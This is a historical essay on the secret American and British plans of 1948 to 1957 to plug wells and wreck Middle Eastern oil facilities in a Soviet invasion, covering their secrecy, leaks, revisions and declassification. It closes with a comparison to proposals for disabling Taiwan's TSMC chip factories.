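The companies worried much less about a leak of the plans to plug wells. Aramco thought it could present these plans to the Saudis as being in their joint interest. Under a typical concession, underground oil belonged to the state until the company extracted it, so a cement plug protected the king's property as well as Aramco's.

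Plugging the wells might have been harder to defend legally than destroying the refineries. NSC 26 discussed damage to a friendly country's "natural resources", and plugging would have affected those resources more directly than blowing up a refinery. But the refinery plan was the one officials thought they could never explain, probably because what mattered politically was whether an action looked like protection or sabotage.

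Aramco's explanation would have been true but incomplete. A well plugged by the method in NSC 26 could never produce again, so the king would have lost his revenue until someone drilled new wells. He might have accepted plugging the wells in a small field as a precaution against fire or sabotage, but he could have inferred from a plan to plug every well that someone expected to lose the country.

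### What secrecy cost

In 1951 George Prussing of the CIA told oil executives that security ranked above the success of the operations. The State Department later put much the same rule in writing, saying it would "subordinate all other denial considerations to security control". In 1953 it judged that officials had carried out the policy only as far as security had allowed, given the politics of the region.

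The Foreign Office would not take plans beyond the point at which carefully screened British or American citizens could keep them completely secret. This excluded the Saudi, Iraqi and other local employees who made up most of the workforce and who, in many places, would have been at the pumps when the order came to destroy the facilities.

Preparing to carry out the plan made it harder to keep secret. Partly because of worries about security, the policy still lacked company organizations, explosives at the pipeline stations and finished plans for Saudi Arabia. Aramco had also come to see its own explosives training as a risk.

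If each of the 45 senior Aramco employees who knew the full plan had a one per cent chance of giving it away in any year, independently of the others, there would have been about a 36 per cent chance of at least one leak in the first year and about a 74 per cent chance over three years. The one per cent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation makes Aramco's belief that a leak was coming seem more reasonable.

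The emphasis on secrecy was probably justified in peacetime, given the governments' other aims. American intelligence thought a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely, while a leak could have damaged the concessions and the regional defence talks at any time. But a denial plan would be useful only if the Soviets did attack, which weakens the argument for putting secrecy first. By 1953 officials had protected the secret fairly well, but the plan itself had become rather weaker.

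### The doubts of autumn 1950

Some American and British officials had questioned the plan long before Aramco pulled back. Everly and Crumpley quote the minutes of a 1950 meeting at which the British said they were committed to it, and that civilian oil experts, not soldiers, would carry out the demolitions. Those present thought the preparations would very likely become known, and discussed the "harmful effect on morale" this would have in Iran and neighbouring countries. They ended the meeting with "serious doubt" about whether to proceed at all.

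This was probably the Anglo-American meeting in Washington on 26 October 1950. *United States–United Kingdom military and political talks on the Near East*, a list of records in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, includes American minutes for that day from a file on Iran. If that was the meeting, the officials doubted the policy in the same month that the two governments formally began discussing it.

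A State Department analysis that November made the moral and political objection more sharply. According to the analysis, the United States would have to work with "the peoples we plan to abandon in war" after liberating them. Charles Yost of the department's Policy Planning Staff may have written it; he sent George McGhee a memorandum on 14 November. Secrecy probably could not have met this objection, because once the refineries were destroyed, everyone in the region would have known who did it, and the Americans would have had to explain both the demolition and the years of silence before it.

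The feared leak came within weeks. In December a Tehran newspaper reported rumours of high-level British talks about destroying Iran's oil industry if war came. According to Everly, the story astonished and worried Iranian politicians. Someone at Anglo-Iranian or in the British government told the company's general manager to deny any knowledge of such a plan. A. T. Chisholm, a company executive, took a translation to the Foreign Office and said the article was "far too near the truth".

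The story did not expose the wider scheme, and Everly describes no formal Iranian protest. Parliament voted to nationalize the industry about three months later, but the existing dispute over revenue and control was serious enough to explain the vote. The one known leak did less damage than officials had feared. It was only a rumour, which the company could deny. Aramco would have found its plans harder to deny if a Saudi official had obtained one of its binders.

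The planning continued despite these doubts. By May 1951 the two governments had divided the region between them, and Prussing was promoting the Aramco model. Everly and Crumpley thought in 1996 that the doubts had apparently led officials to abandon the plan in the early 1950s, but the State Department's later reports show that officials carried on without telling the host governments.

It is uncertain whether the Saudis ever found out. Hart, who returned as ambassador from 1961 to 1965, never told them but suspected that someone else had. Unredacted says it is not known whether King Saud, who succeeded his father in 1953, was aware of the plans. Secrecy may have prevented a crisis, but David Long, a retired State Department official, told Everly and Crumpley that the Saudis and their neighbours had always doubted that the United States would come to their aid.

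### Did anyone mean the plans to deter an attack?

A threat can deter an adversary only if he knows about it, believes it, and cares about what he would lose. The Soviets do not seem to have known about the denial plans, and nobody appears to have tried to tell them.

NSC 26 listed two purposes, denying oil to the Soviet Union and protecting the reserves. It did not list deterring an invasion, and neither did the National Security Council's shorter NSC 26/2, the State Department's 1953 report or the British statement attached to that report. In these documents, officials described what they would do if deterrence failed.

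British and American officials discussed preventing an attack by other means. On 24 October 1950, two days before the Washington meeting, the British diplomat B. A. B. Burrows asked McGhee to consider stationing American forces in the Middle East. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Howard, 1950) records Burrows's argument that troops able to respond quickly to a local war, like the one in Korea, would help to prevent both such a war and a global one. Britain proposed to send a brigade of its own into Iran. McGhee replied that the chance of sending American forces was remote because the United States was short of men and equipment.

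In December McGhee suggested bringing Greece and Turkey into NATO instead, and they joined in February 1952. A Soviet army heading for the Gulf would have had to pass by or through Turkey, whose large army could have cut it off or counterattacked. McGhee later told Everly and Crumpley that this "saved the Middle East", though nobody has shown that Moscow was about to invade. Still, the alliance could serve as a deterrent in a way the secret denial plans could not, because it was public and made clear to Moscow that an attack would mean a wider war.

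### What Moscow could have known

No document described in the accounts of the plans shows that Soviet leaders knew about them, but the Soviets had opportunities to find out. Soviet embassy staff in Tehran could read the newspapers. Three Soviet agents also held well-placed British posts during the early talks: Kim Philby and Guy Burgess in Washington, and Donald Maclean at the Foreign Office in London. Nothing shows that any of them passed on the denial plans, but keeping the plans secret from the Saudi government did not necessarily keep them secret from Moscow.

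Soviet planners could also have guessed that the oil facilities would be destroyed. In August 1942 their own side had wrecked the Maikop oil fields in the Caucasus before the Germans arrived, and they had good reason to expect the same in the Middle East, which American intelligence officers had taken for granted in 1948. Howard also recorded McGhee's understanding that bombing would neutralize the fields whichever side held them, which was one reason the Americans planned to fight without Middle Eastern oil. If Soviet officers reasoned the same way, announcing the plans would have added little to any existing deterrent effect.

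### Would disclosure have worked?

If Washington had told Moscow in 1951 that an invading army would find only wreckage, the effect would have depended on what the Soviets wanted. The warning might have made them hesitate if they needed fuel for a short campaign. But selective demolition was supposed to put the plant out of action for only 6 to 12 months, and plugging was meant to preserve the oil. These limits made the plans attractive to the owners but weak as a threat, because a Soviet Union that expected to keep the region could have repaired the plant and drilled past the plugs.

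If Moscow wanted mainly to deprive the West of oil, the American and British plans would have helped it do so. If it wanted to remove Western air bases, which seems more likely in a general war, the state of the refineries would hardly have mattered.

Such a warning might also have encouraged the Soviets. Both versions of the policy paper stated that the plans did not lessen the importance of holding the oil areas, but it would have been difficult to promise to defend a refinery while describing plans to destroy it. In a speech in January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had left South Korea outside the American defence line in the Pacific. North Korea invaded that June, and critics blamed Acheson for inviting the attack. Historians still argue about whether the speech had any influence, but officials in 1951 would have been very reluctant to say anything similar about the Gulf.

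Publicity would also have weakened the threat. The Saudi government could have ordered Aramco to hand over the explosives, and Iraq could have put permanent guards at Kirkuk. A private warning to Moscow would not have avoided this, because the Soviets could have published it. They would have gained a propaganda success in every oil-producing country, and the host governments would probably then have dismantled the plans.

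## From destruction to conservation: how the policy changed, ended and became public

In March 1953, seven weeks after Dwight Eisenhower became president, a State Department report suggested that the National Security Council review the whole denial programme. Walter Bedell Smith, who had just moved to the department from the CIA and knew both agencies' roles in the programme, signed the report. According to Everly, Smith told colleagues that he was "vexed" by the programme.

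The review led to three policy papers in less than four years. By the last one, destroying the oil facilities had become a job for the armed forces alone.

### Why the policy needed a review

Smith's report began with what had changed since December 1948, when the Council's staff wrote NSC 26/2. The United States now imported about 600,000 more barrels of oil a day than it exported, double the 1949 figure according to Everly. Europe was using much more oil too. Exploration had proved vast new reserves in the Middle East, and American and British companies had spent heavily on wells, pipelines and refineries there. Iran had nationalized its oil industry, and its exports had stopped. Everly adds that British demand for imported oil had grown from 126 million barrels a year to 161 million in three years.

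In 1948 the planners had thought mostly about how captured oil would help the Soviet army, but by 1952 the harm to the West from losing that oil was harder to ignore. A paper in the State Department's files on strategic materials named the Middle East and the Caribbean, mainly Venezuela, as the only regions that could meet the import needs of the other non-communist countries. It described foreign oil as indispensable to Europe's economy and warned that access to it would become more critical the later a war came. If the Middle Eastern wells had burned for months or lost their pressure, the Allies would have had little besides Venezuelan oil to fall back on.

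The programme was also in poor shape. Aramco had stopped its surface planning, and Anglo-Iranian had left Iran. Smith noted that since April 1951 the State Department had received no formal change in the military view of whether the Allies could hold the region. The generals may simply not have changed their minds, but the case for destroying the oil rested on their two-year-old forecast.

In August the department proposed replacing the four policy papers then in force with one short document. It also wanted to leave well plugging to the companies and host governments unless a company asked for help. In December the Council's Planning Board, which drafted policy papers, took almost the opposite approach.

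### Three papers compared

The National Security Council's Planning Board circulated its draft, NSC 176, on 22 December 1953, after a committee had examined whether the United States needed such a policy. The board decided that it did, but changed the main aims to conserving the oil for later Western use and keeping Soviet forces from using it on the spot. Denying it to the Soviet Union for general use became less important. Well plugging, which Truman's policy had left for further study, became part of the plans wherever the United States was responsible.

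The draft also added Jordan, Israel, Syria and Lebanon, which had pipelines, terminals or refineries but little or no oil of their own. The Secretary of State was to work out who should be responsible for them.

Eisenhower approved a new policy, NSC 5401, in 1954. Everly describes it as a compromise between conservation and denial. It put more emphasis on plugging wells in time, kept the ground demolitions, and added American air strikes in case the companies could not carry out the demolitions. The National Security Council replaced it with NSC 5714 in 1957.

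| | NSC 176 (draft, December 1953) | NSC 5401 (1954) | NSC 5714 (1957) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Save the oil for later Western use and deny it to Soviet forces in the region | Conserve the oil, but keep the means to deny it | Protect the facilities, use them in wartime where possible, and save the oil for recovery after a war |
| Who acts | The Defense Department in Saudi Arabia, once the Saudis agree; Britain in Iraq and Iran | Company staff, with the CIA | Companies and host governments, with American or British guidance |
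| Host governments | The Secretary of State seeks Saudi consent "when appropriate" | Probably much as in NSC 176 | Partners in protecting facilities and plugging wells |
| Well plugging | Part of every American plan | More emphasis, and faster | Planned with the companies and host governments |
| Last resort | Armed forces destroy surface facilities by any available means | American air strikes | Direct military action, the only form of denial left |

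NSC 176 gave the Saudis less say than the table may suggest. The United States needed their consent to prepare the demolition and plugging properly, but if the Soviets attacked before the Saudi government had agreed, any American forces immediately available would apparently carry out the work anyway.

The Planning Board attached no cost estimate because it expected no unusual spending. This meant that nobody would pay for extra troops, and the Defense Department was already unwilling to promise any for demolition on the ground.

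### George Weber's case for stopping

By 1956 the programme was growing again, according to Everly. Denial plans now covered an American-owned refinery in Lebanon and a British one in Egypt, and Syria's first refinery was to have a plan once it was built. The United States took responsibility for planning in the Neutral Zone, the desert between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The British identified refineries and pipelines in Israel and Turkey as later targets. The State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA proposed continuing the policy essentially unchanged.

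George Weber, a 31-year-old member of the Council's staff, wanted to end "the whole operation". He had helped the committee whose recommendations led to NSC 5401. Weber argued that the policy dealt only with a war against the Soviet Union, although Arab nationalism now also threatened Western control of the oil. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. Weber also thought that the more the companies trained their staff in selective demolition, the more likely a leak became. He doubted that the risk was worth taking if the Soviets would wreck the plant anyway when they retreated.

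Nationalism alone does not show that a plan for a Soviet war was useless, but it is a much stronger argument against the plan when combined with the danger of a leak. In 1949 a leak would have embarrassed the United States, and a company might have lost its concession. In 1956 Nasser's radio stations could have broadcast it to the whole Arab world, and nationalists in every oil-producing country would have had proof that the companies were ready to wreck their country's oil industry. The United States was running a growing risk in peacetime to prepare for an invasion that might never come. According to Unredacted, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Iran had assumed that the Red Army had designs on the Gulf states, but the joint intelligence estimates made in Washington in 1948 and 1949 had judged a deliberate attack unlikely.

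The Suez war that autumn supported Weber's main point. In November, after Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, Syrian troops blew up pumping stations on the Iraq Petroleum Company's pipeline to the Mediterranean. Europe lost most of its Iraqi oil for months, even though the Soviet Union had not invaded the Middle East. Guards, spare pumps and better relations with the governments along the route might have prevented or limited that loss, but explosives under Aramco's refinery could not.

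In a memorandum to Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, Weber urged the Council to "review very carefully the wisdom of such a program". Everly places Weber's change of mind in 1956, but Cutler was away from the White House from spring 1955 until January 1957. The memorandum may therefore date from early 1957, which would fit Everly's statement that Eisenhower approved a replacement policy a few months later.

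Everly credits Weber with starting the change. That is plausible, since three much larger agencies had wanted to continue the policy, but by the time Weber challenged it, Aramco had already weakened it and the Suez crisis had made it look out of date.

### What "direct military action" replaced

The Planning Board circulated NSC 5714 on 29 May 1957, and Eisenhower approved it, probably in June. Its title mentioned only the protection and conservation of Middle Eastern oil. The annex still defined denial, and a short paragraph near the end limited planning for it to "direct military actions" in the event of war or an imminent seizure of the area.

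William Rountree, who headed Near Eastern affairs at the State Department, explained the change in a memo on the draft. He wrote that covert denial by civilian agencies had become impracticable. He did not go into the reasons, which included Aramco's refusal, the uncertain supply of volunteers, and the growing number of local employees who might notice something.

NSC 5714 named no units, weapons or targets. Its wording could have covered army engineers, Marines or aircraft. In practice it probably meant bombing, because the Defense Department was reluctant to promise troops.

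This meant the oil companies no longer had to hide explosives or train staff. A leaked Pentagon war plan would also have harmed them less than a Saudi inspector finding explosives in a storeroom. But bombers could not destroy just a few valves and spare the rest of a refinery, so if war came, the owners could expect to get back much less than under the plans that Prussing, the CIA's man on the programme, had worked out with them.

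IranWire writes that American forces would have destroyed the facilities if the Soviets seized them. NSC 5714 called for action before any seizure, which was the purpose of denial, though aircraft could also have attacked afterwards.

Expectations about the war had also changed. The planners of 1948 had imagined a long campaign in which Soviet tanks might reach Suez on captured petrol. NSC 5714 stated that Middle Eastern oil would be of little importance during the first nuclear exchange of a general war. If hydrogen bombs decided the war within days or weeks, Soviet tanks would matter less, and the strongest remaining reason to care about the wells would be that survivors needed oil to rebuild.

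The largest change was perhaps the new role for host governments. American officials were to work with them and the companies to guard against sabotage, advise them on keeping plants running under air attack, and plan with them how to plug wells. IranWire reports that local governments were still not informed, which is probably true of the plans for military destruction, but NSC 5714 could not have worked as written unless someone told them about the other measures. Everly found no record of whether any of them agreed to cooperate.

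The United States took responsibility for Saudi Arabia and Lebanon and, if necessary, for Turkey and Israel. Britain remained responsible for Iraq and Iran. For the time being, neither country could look after the pipelines across Jordan and, apparently, Syria. These pipelines were among the easiest targets for the sabotage that the new policy was meant to prevent.

Other plans soon shifted toward conservation too. In 1957, Everly writes, the British judged a Soviet invasion unlikely and refined their plans to protect the oil installations of Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar from "Egyptian subversion". An American policy paper from about 1958, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960*, gave two primary objectives for the region. The first was to prevent Soviet domination, which by then meant political influence more than invasion, and the second was to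 keep enough oil flowing to Western Europe on reasonable terms. Everly says this wider policy, which was separate from NSC 5714, allowed for force against Arab nationalists as a last resort; the aim would have been to keep the oil flowing.

### The last explosives and the last document

According to Everly, Bill Otto's orders to destroy Aramco's ten tons of explosives came after the policy changed. The explosives had therefore probably stayed on the company's property for about five years after Aramco asked the government to remove them. The blast that destroyed them rattled windows miles away. Otto cleared the Trans-Arabian Pipeline's smaller stocks in the late 1950s.

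With that, the covert programme in Saudi Arabia was over. The paper policy lasted longer, because nobody seems to have cancelled NSC 5714. The last known document is a short State Department memorandum, which Everly dates to 1963. The Kennedy White House had asked whether the policy should be rescinded, and the department's secretariat wanted comments from a Mr Dinsmore by the end of the week. It asked him to consider:

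- whether NSC 5714 still represented American policy;
- if not, whether any other paper or exchange of letters set out a policy that departments could use;
- if there was none, whether they could do without one or needed a new paper.

The file contains no reply. IranWire says the White House sent the query to the National Security Council, but the surviving memorandum passed between State Department officials.

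The headline of the National Security Archive's *British Plans Envisioned Using Nuclear Weapons as an Option* states that the denial policy lasted at least until the Kennedy administration. This is correct in the sense that nobody had revoked the policy before then. But the secretariat's questions suggest that it did not know whether anybody still relied on the paper, and that it was clearing out old files rather than reviewing a working plan. No known document shows anyone preparing to destroy oil facilities under NSC 5714 in the 1960s.

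### A mistake in Missouri

The policy became public in 1985, when an archivist at the Truman Library in Independence, Missouri, released NSC 26/2 by mistake. IranWire reports that other libraries had received copies on microfiche before anyone noticed. The National Security Council then took the rare step of reclassifying the paper. Everly writes that the National Archives considered the release of the 36-year-old paper the worst security breach in its history.

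Reclassifying the original did not secure the copies. In the mid-1990s Everly heard about lawsuits over the breach and began investigating with Crumpley for the Kansas City Star. Late in 1995 the newspaper found a microfilm copy at the University of Kansas library, where it had gone unnoticed for about ten years. Council officials declassified the plan in February 1996, partly because of this discovery, and the Star published its story on 25 February.

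Everly and Crumpley reported that officials had apparently abandoned the plan in the early 1950s. This was a reasonable conclusion, because after December 1950 the plan no longer appeared in the records they could see, the Marines had withdrawn earlier that year, and Parker Hart believed that the plan had ended soon after he left Dhahran in 1951. A British Embassy spokesman told them that any papers London might have did not yet seem to be in the public domain.

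Later releases showed that they were wrong by at least several years. The State Department was still reporting on the programme in 1953, and NSC 176, which the National Archives released in part in February 2006, shows that the Council's planners were drafting a new version of the policy that December. The covert programme ran until 1957, and the policy formally outlived it. Aramco's full cooperation did end in the early 1950s, and Hart and his successor at Dhahran could easily have mistaken that for the end of the whole programme.

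In about 2015 Everly spent a few weeks in Britain's National Archives at Kew and found files that filled in much of the CIA's work with the companies, as well as the British plans. The National Security Archive posted a selection in June 2016, and Politico published his article. The excerpt in History News Network's *U.S., Britain Developed Plans to Disable or Destroy Middle Eastern Oil Facilities* is more qualified on the nuclear question than the Archive's headline. It says British officers regarded nuclear bombs as an option until demolition on the ground became possible.

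### What the censors left out

The American papers still have gaps, most of which seem to hide references to the CIA. One clause of NSC 176 authorized the Secretary of State to give Britain the plans for the Gulf sheikhdoms, but some text after the words "plans developed" has been deleted. The matching clause in NSC 5714 has no deletions and refers to plans developed and material delivered by the Central Intelligence Agency, so the missing words in NSC 176 are probably much the same.

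According to the State Department's progress report of August 1953, the Secretary of State sent "identical" letters about the programme on 9 July. The only recipient still named is the Secretary of Defense, and the other was very likely the director of the CIA. In the March 1953 report, the censors removed most of a paragraph about who had been responsible for organizing and training company staff before the consul general at Dhahran formally took over in June 1952.

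The redactions were not entirely consistent. The record of the 1952 London talks has a blank in the American list of participants but names MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, in the British one. One of the duties of Mr Thomas, the security officer whom Britain sent to Bahrain, is missing, as are the names of some of the bodies he was supposed to connect. Unredacted also found it odd that Britain had released papers about using nuclear weapons in the Middle East while MI6 still would not acknowledge its part in the Iranian coup of 1953.

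According to the codes beside the deletions in NSC 176, officials withheld text to protect intelligence sources and methods and to avoid seriously harming relations with a foreign government. They were still applying the second reason in 2006, about 25 years after Saudi Arabia took full ownership of Aramco.

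## Comparison with proposals to disable Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced computer chips. Since 2021, several American writers, politicians and former officials have suggested disabling its chip factories, known as fabs, if China invades. Most of the discussion concerns one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. It had 69.9 per cent of that market in 2025, according to figures in Herald Business. Samsung came second with 7.2 per cent.

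The idea has a lot in common with the oil plans, but it is not a confirmed government plan. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower approved the oil policy, and their officials put explosives in the field. For Taiwan there are only published proposals, personal remarks and press reports based on unnamed sources.

### The American proposals

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the journal of the US Army War College, makes the fullest case for destroying Taiwan's chip factories. It was the college's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. Its popularity does not make it Army policy, and a War College podcast with McKinney and Harris opens with a notice that their views are their own.

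Like the oil planners of 1948, McKinney and Harris started from a pessimistic military forecast. They thought China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris argued that if Washington could not stop an invasion, it should make the outcome so damaging to China that Beijing would not want to try.

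They proposed that the United States and Taiwan plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" and threaten to destroy TSMC's plants. Chinese factories had made only 6 per cent of the chips China used in 2020, so the loss would have crippled its high-tech industry in the middle of a war. The proposal had several other parts:

- An automatic mechanism would start the destruction once someone had confirmed an invasion.
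- Taiwan's leaders would announce in advance that they would not let the industry fall into an adversary's hands.
- The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their rapid evacuation.
- Taiwan would publish plans to attack chip plants in mainland China with missiles.
- Washington would prepare a ban on chip exports to China with South Korea and other allies.

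McKinney and Harris also wanted Washington to assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China would find it easier to wait.

Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, spoke as if the United States would act itself. He said at a conference on 10 November 2022 that China would have a monopoly like OPEC's over oil if it took the factories intact, but that he didn't "think we would ever allow" it (Army Technology, *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*). In March 2023, he told a reporter that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". The reporter suspected that a former adviser with high clearances would know whether a plan existed, but noted that O'Brien had not said there was one (Semafor, *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades*, 2023).

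Less than two weeks later, O'Brien distanced himself from the remark while in Taipei. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) quotes him as saying instead that the chip industry would not survive a war with China. This statement predicts war damage without committing the United States to any action.

In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, told a conference in California that the United States could warn China it would "blow up TSMC". He was giving an example of the ideas in circulation and added, "I'm not promoting the idea", according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023), but he said American policymakers were debating it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year.

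Elbridge Colby, a defence strategist who had served in the first Trump administration, was more persistent. He wrote in May 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict* reports that he also argued that the matter was too important to be "just Taiwan's decision", and that Taiwan would invite an attack if it seemed unwilling to destroy the company.

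### What Taiwan and the companies say

The nearest thing to evidence of an American plan is a Bloomberg report of 7 October 2022. According to Taiwan News's summary, an unnamed US official said the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and, in the worst case, destroy its facilities. Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, answered questions about the report in parliament five days later. Taiwan News called the answer a denial, but the words it reported were a little weaker. Chen declined to comment on foreign media and argued that destroying the plants would be unnecessary, because China could not make chips once foreign suppliers had cut them off.

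After Moulton's remark, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said more bluntly that the armed forces were there to defend the island's people and resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities, Taiwan News reported.

TSMC's position is close to Chen's. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said in a CNN (2022) interview broadcast on 31 July that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He said an invasion would make the factories "non-operable" because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering help.

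In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of these machines. The full story, carried by TechCentral, relied on anonymous sources. Two of them said that American officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American departments did not reply.

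In the CNN interview, Liu described factories that would stop for lack of outside help. He did not mention anyone switching them off, so the transcript doesn't really support Bloomberg's suggestion that he had hinted at this capability. The 2024 report is credible evidence that a technical means exists, but it does not show that any government has decided to use it.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

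Colby's remarks became more important in 2025, when President Trump nominated him as under secretary of defense for policy, one of the Pentagon's main planning positions. The confirmation hearings brought his posts about TSMC back into the news, and Hioe (2025), writing in the Taiwan-based magazine *New Bloom*, described alarm and anger on the island. The Senate confirmed Colby that April by 54 votes to 45 (Taipei Times, 2025). He had publicly favoured destroying the fabs, but he did so as a private citizen, and his statements do not show what the department decided.

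Taiwanese media were still discussing the same remarks in August 2026. 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), an article about whether the United States or China would destroy TSMC in a war, reports that O'Brien had by then clarified the 2023 comment three times. It also reports the view of Taiwan's economics ministry that broken supply lines and unstable electricity would soon paralyse the plants even if nobody damaged them. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had told an American interviewer that a war would destroy the company along with everything else.

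The article's main news was a set of promises from a social media account linked to Beijing. The account suggested that after unification TSMC should keep its managerial independence and its technology, gain better access to the mainland market, and share the benefits with smaller firms and ordinary Taiwanese. The promises did not come from the Chinese government itself and may be unreliable, but they were clearly meant for the people who would have to cooperate in any plan to disable the fabs.

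American writers, meanwhile, were arguing about the industry's wider effect on the risk of war. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that TSMC's foreign suppliers, above all ASML, deter China more than TSMC itself does. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) fears that TSMC's $250 billion investment in ten American plants will give the United States a stake in defending Taiwan, and argues that protecting fabs is no reason to fight China.

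### The oil plans and the chip proposals compared

| | Oil plans, 1948–57 | Destroying the fabs, as in *Broken Nest* | Remote shutdown, as reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the plant | Mostly American and British companies, under concessions | TSMC, a Taiwanese company | TSMC; ASML makes and services the machines |
| Host government's consent | None on record | Essential, since Taiwan would make the threat jointly with Washington | Not reported |
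| Who would act | Company staff, army engineers or aircraft | Taiwan, through an automatic mechanism; O'Brien and Moulton spoke of the United States | ASML or TSMC |
| Who gives the order | The US Secretary of State or the British authorities, after consultation | Whoever confirms that an invasion has begun | Not reported |
| Preparation | Explosives, written instructions and assigned staff, mainly at Aramco | Proposed only | A means of shutting the machines down; Dutch simulations |
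| Secret or declared | Secret, even from the host governments | Declared, in order to deter | Disclosed by unnamed sources; no company comment |
| Restoration | Intended in the American plans, not in the British plan for Iraq | The threat relies on economic damage that lasts for years | Not reported |

Neither O'Brien nor McKinney and Harris used the oil plans as a precedent. O'Brien compared destroying the fabs with Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany. The attack killed more than a thousand sailors from a country that had been Britain's ally a few weeks earlier. McKinney and Harris cited Sweden's wartime threat to wreck its own iron ore mines if Germany invaded, which is closer to Taiwan deciding to destroy its own fabs. The French case is closer to the United States deciding to destroy them without Taiwan's agreement. The oil plans were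 nearer to the French case, because foreigners would have done the damage and the countries concerned had not agreed to it.

### Where the oil plans are a useful guide

Aramco pulled back because it feared losing its concession if the plans leaked. TSMC has no foreign concession to lose in Taiwan, but its customers can take their orders elsewhere. In June 2024, Taiwan News reported, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that clients had discussed moving production off the island, but that moving all of it was impossible. Openly preparing to wreck its own plants would give those clients another reason to leave. Liu had told CNN he hoped the world would not discriminate against Taiwanese business because of a dispute with the neighbours.

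If the promises from the Beijing-linked account convinced TSMC's managers that they could keep their company after a Chinese victory, some might be less willing to help disable its factories. The oil companies did not face this temptation. Nobody at Aramco could have expected to keep running the Saudi fields under Soviet occupation.

Secrecy would also hinder preparation, even under a declared policy. Taiwan could announce that it would destroy the fabs, but it would have to hide its method, or an invader would first attack the means of destroying them. This is a particular problem for evacuating the engineers. McKinney and Harris wanted plans to do so rapidly, but Chiu said in October 2022 that the military's war games had included no such scenario. Aramco wanted 24 hours just to brief its staff. If an invasion might succeed in 14 hours, an unrehearsed evacuation would probably rescue very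 few people, and starting it early could cause the panic that the government most wanted to avoid.

The automatic mechanism is meant to avoid the delay in the oil plans, under which ministers had to decide and consult an ally first. It would save time and might convince Beijing that Taiwan's leaders could not back out. But someone would still have to confirm the invasion, and that person would in effect be giving the order. It is also unclear what would count as an invasion, since China might begin with a blockade or by seizing a small outlying island. By Flournoy's estimate, a false alarm at TSMC would cost the world two trillion dollars in a year, much more than one at an oil refinery would have.

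Britain and the United States disagreed about how much of a refinery to destroy and whose consent they needed first. The disagreement over Taiwan is more basic, because Taiwan's government has rejected the idea altogether. Hioe (2023) points out that an American attack on the fabs would be an act of war, which Taiwan's forces would resist, and that the proposals take little account of what the Taiwanese might decide for themselves. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, published in The National Interest as a reply to McKinney and Harris, objects on military grounds that Taiwan would need advanced chips to build missiles during the war, so destroying TSMC would help China. This matters only if the fighting lasts long enough for new missiles to reach the front, but McKinney and Harris want Beijing to expect a long defence.

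Colby's answer that the decision is not Taiwan's alone is somewhat persuasive, because so many countries depend on the chips. Officials in London and Washington thought much the same about Middle Eastern oil, and they could act on that view because their own citizens ran the refineries.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The oil plans were secret and could not deter anyone unaware of them, but China knows about the Taiwan proposals. In March 2023 its foreign minister, Qin Gang, publicly asked why the United States was secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article against threatening TSMC cites his question and calls such talk a gift to Chinese propagandists. For example, the edited clip of Moulton spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, without the part in which he declined to endorse the idea. Officials in the 1950s had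 worried that Arab nationalists would exploit a leaked denial plan, much as Chinese media have exploited remarks made at open conferences.

Beijing may not believe the threat. Taiwan's ministers have said they do not want the fabs destroyed, so the United States would have to attack a friendly territory, at enormous cost to its own economy. The new plants in the United States might make the threat more believable, since Washington would have less to lose. But Moulton concluded that the same investment might lead China to think the Americans no longer needed Taiwan enough to defend it.

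The CFR article also argues that China is unlikely to invade to get TSMC, and unlikely to hold back because it would inherit a ruined industry. The first point is persuasive, since China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed. The second is less certain, because a chip shortage would hurt China whatever its reason for invading. But if Liu, Chang and the economics ministry are right that a war would stop the fabs anyway, China would face the same shortage with or without a demolition plan. The threat of demolition would then add little except the certainty that the plants could not restart soon. McKinney and Harris themselves thought that none of their proposed punishments would be enough on its own.

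The other large difference is who controls the plants. The CIA could work through Aramco because Americans owned and ran it, whereas Taiwanese engineers run TSMC's fabs in Taiwan under Taiwanese law. To disable them, Washington would have to persuade Taiwan to cooperate, bomb the fabs, or work through their foreign suppliers.

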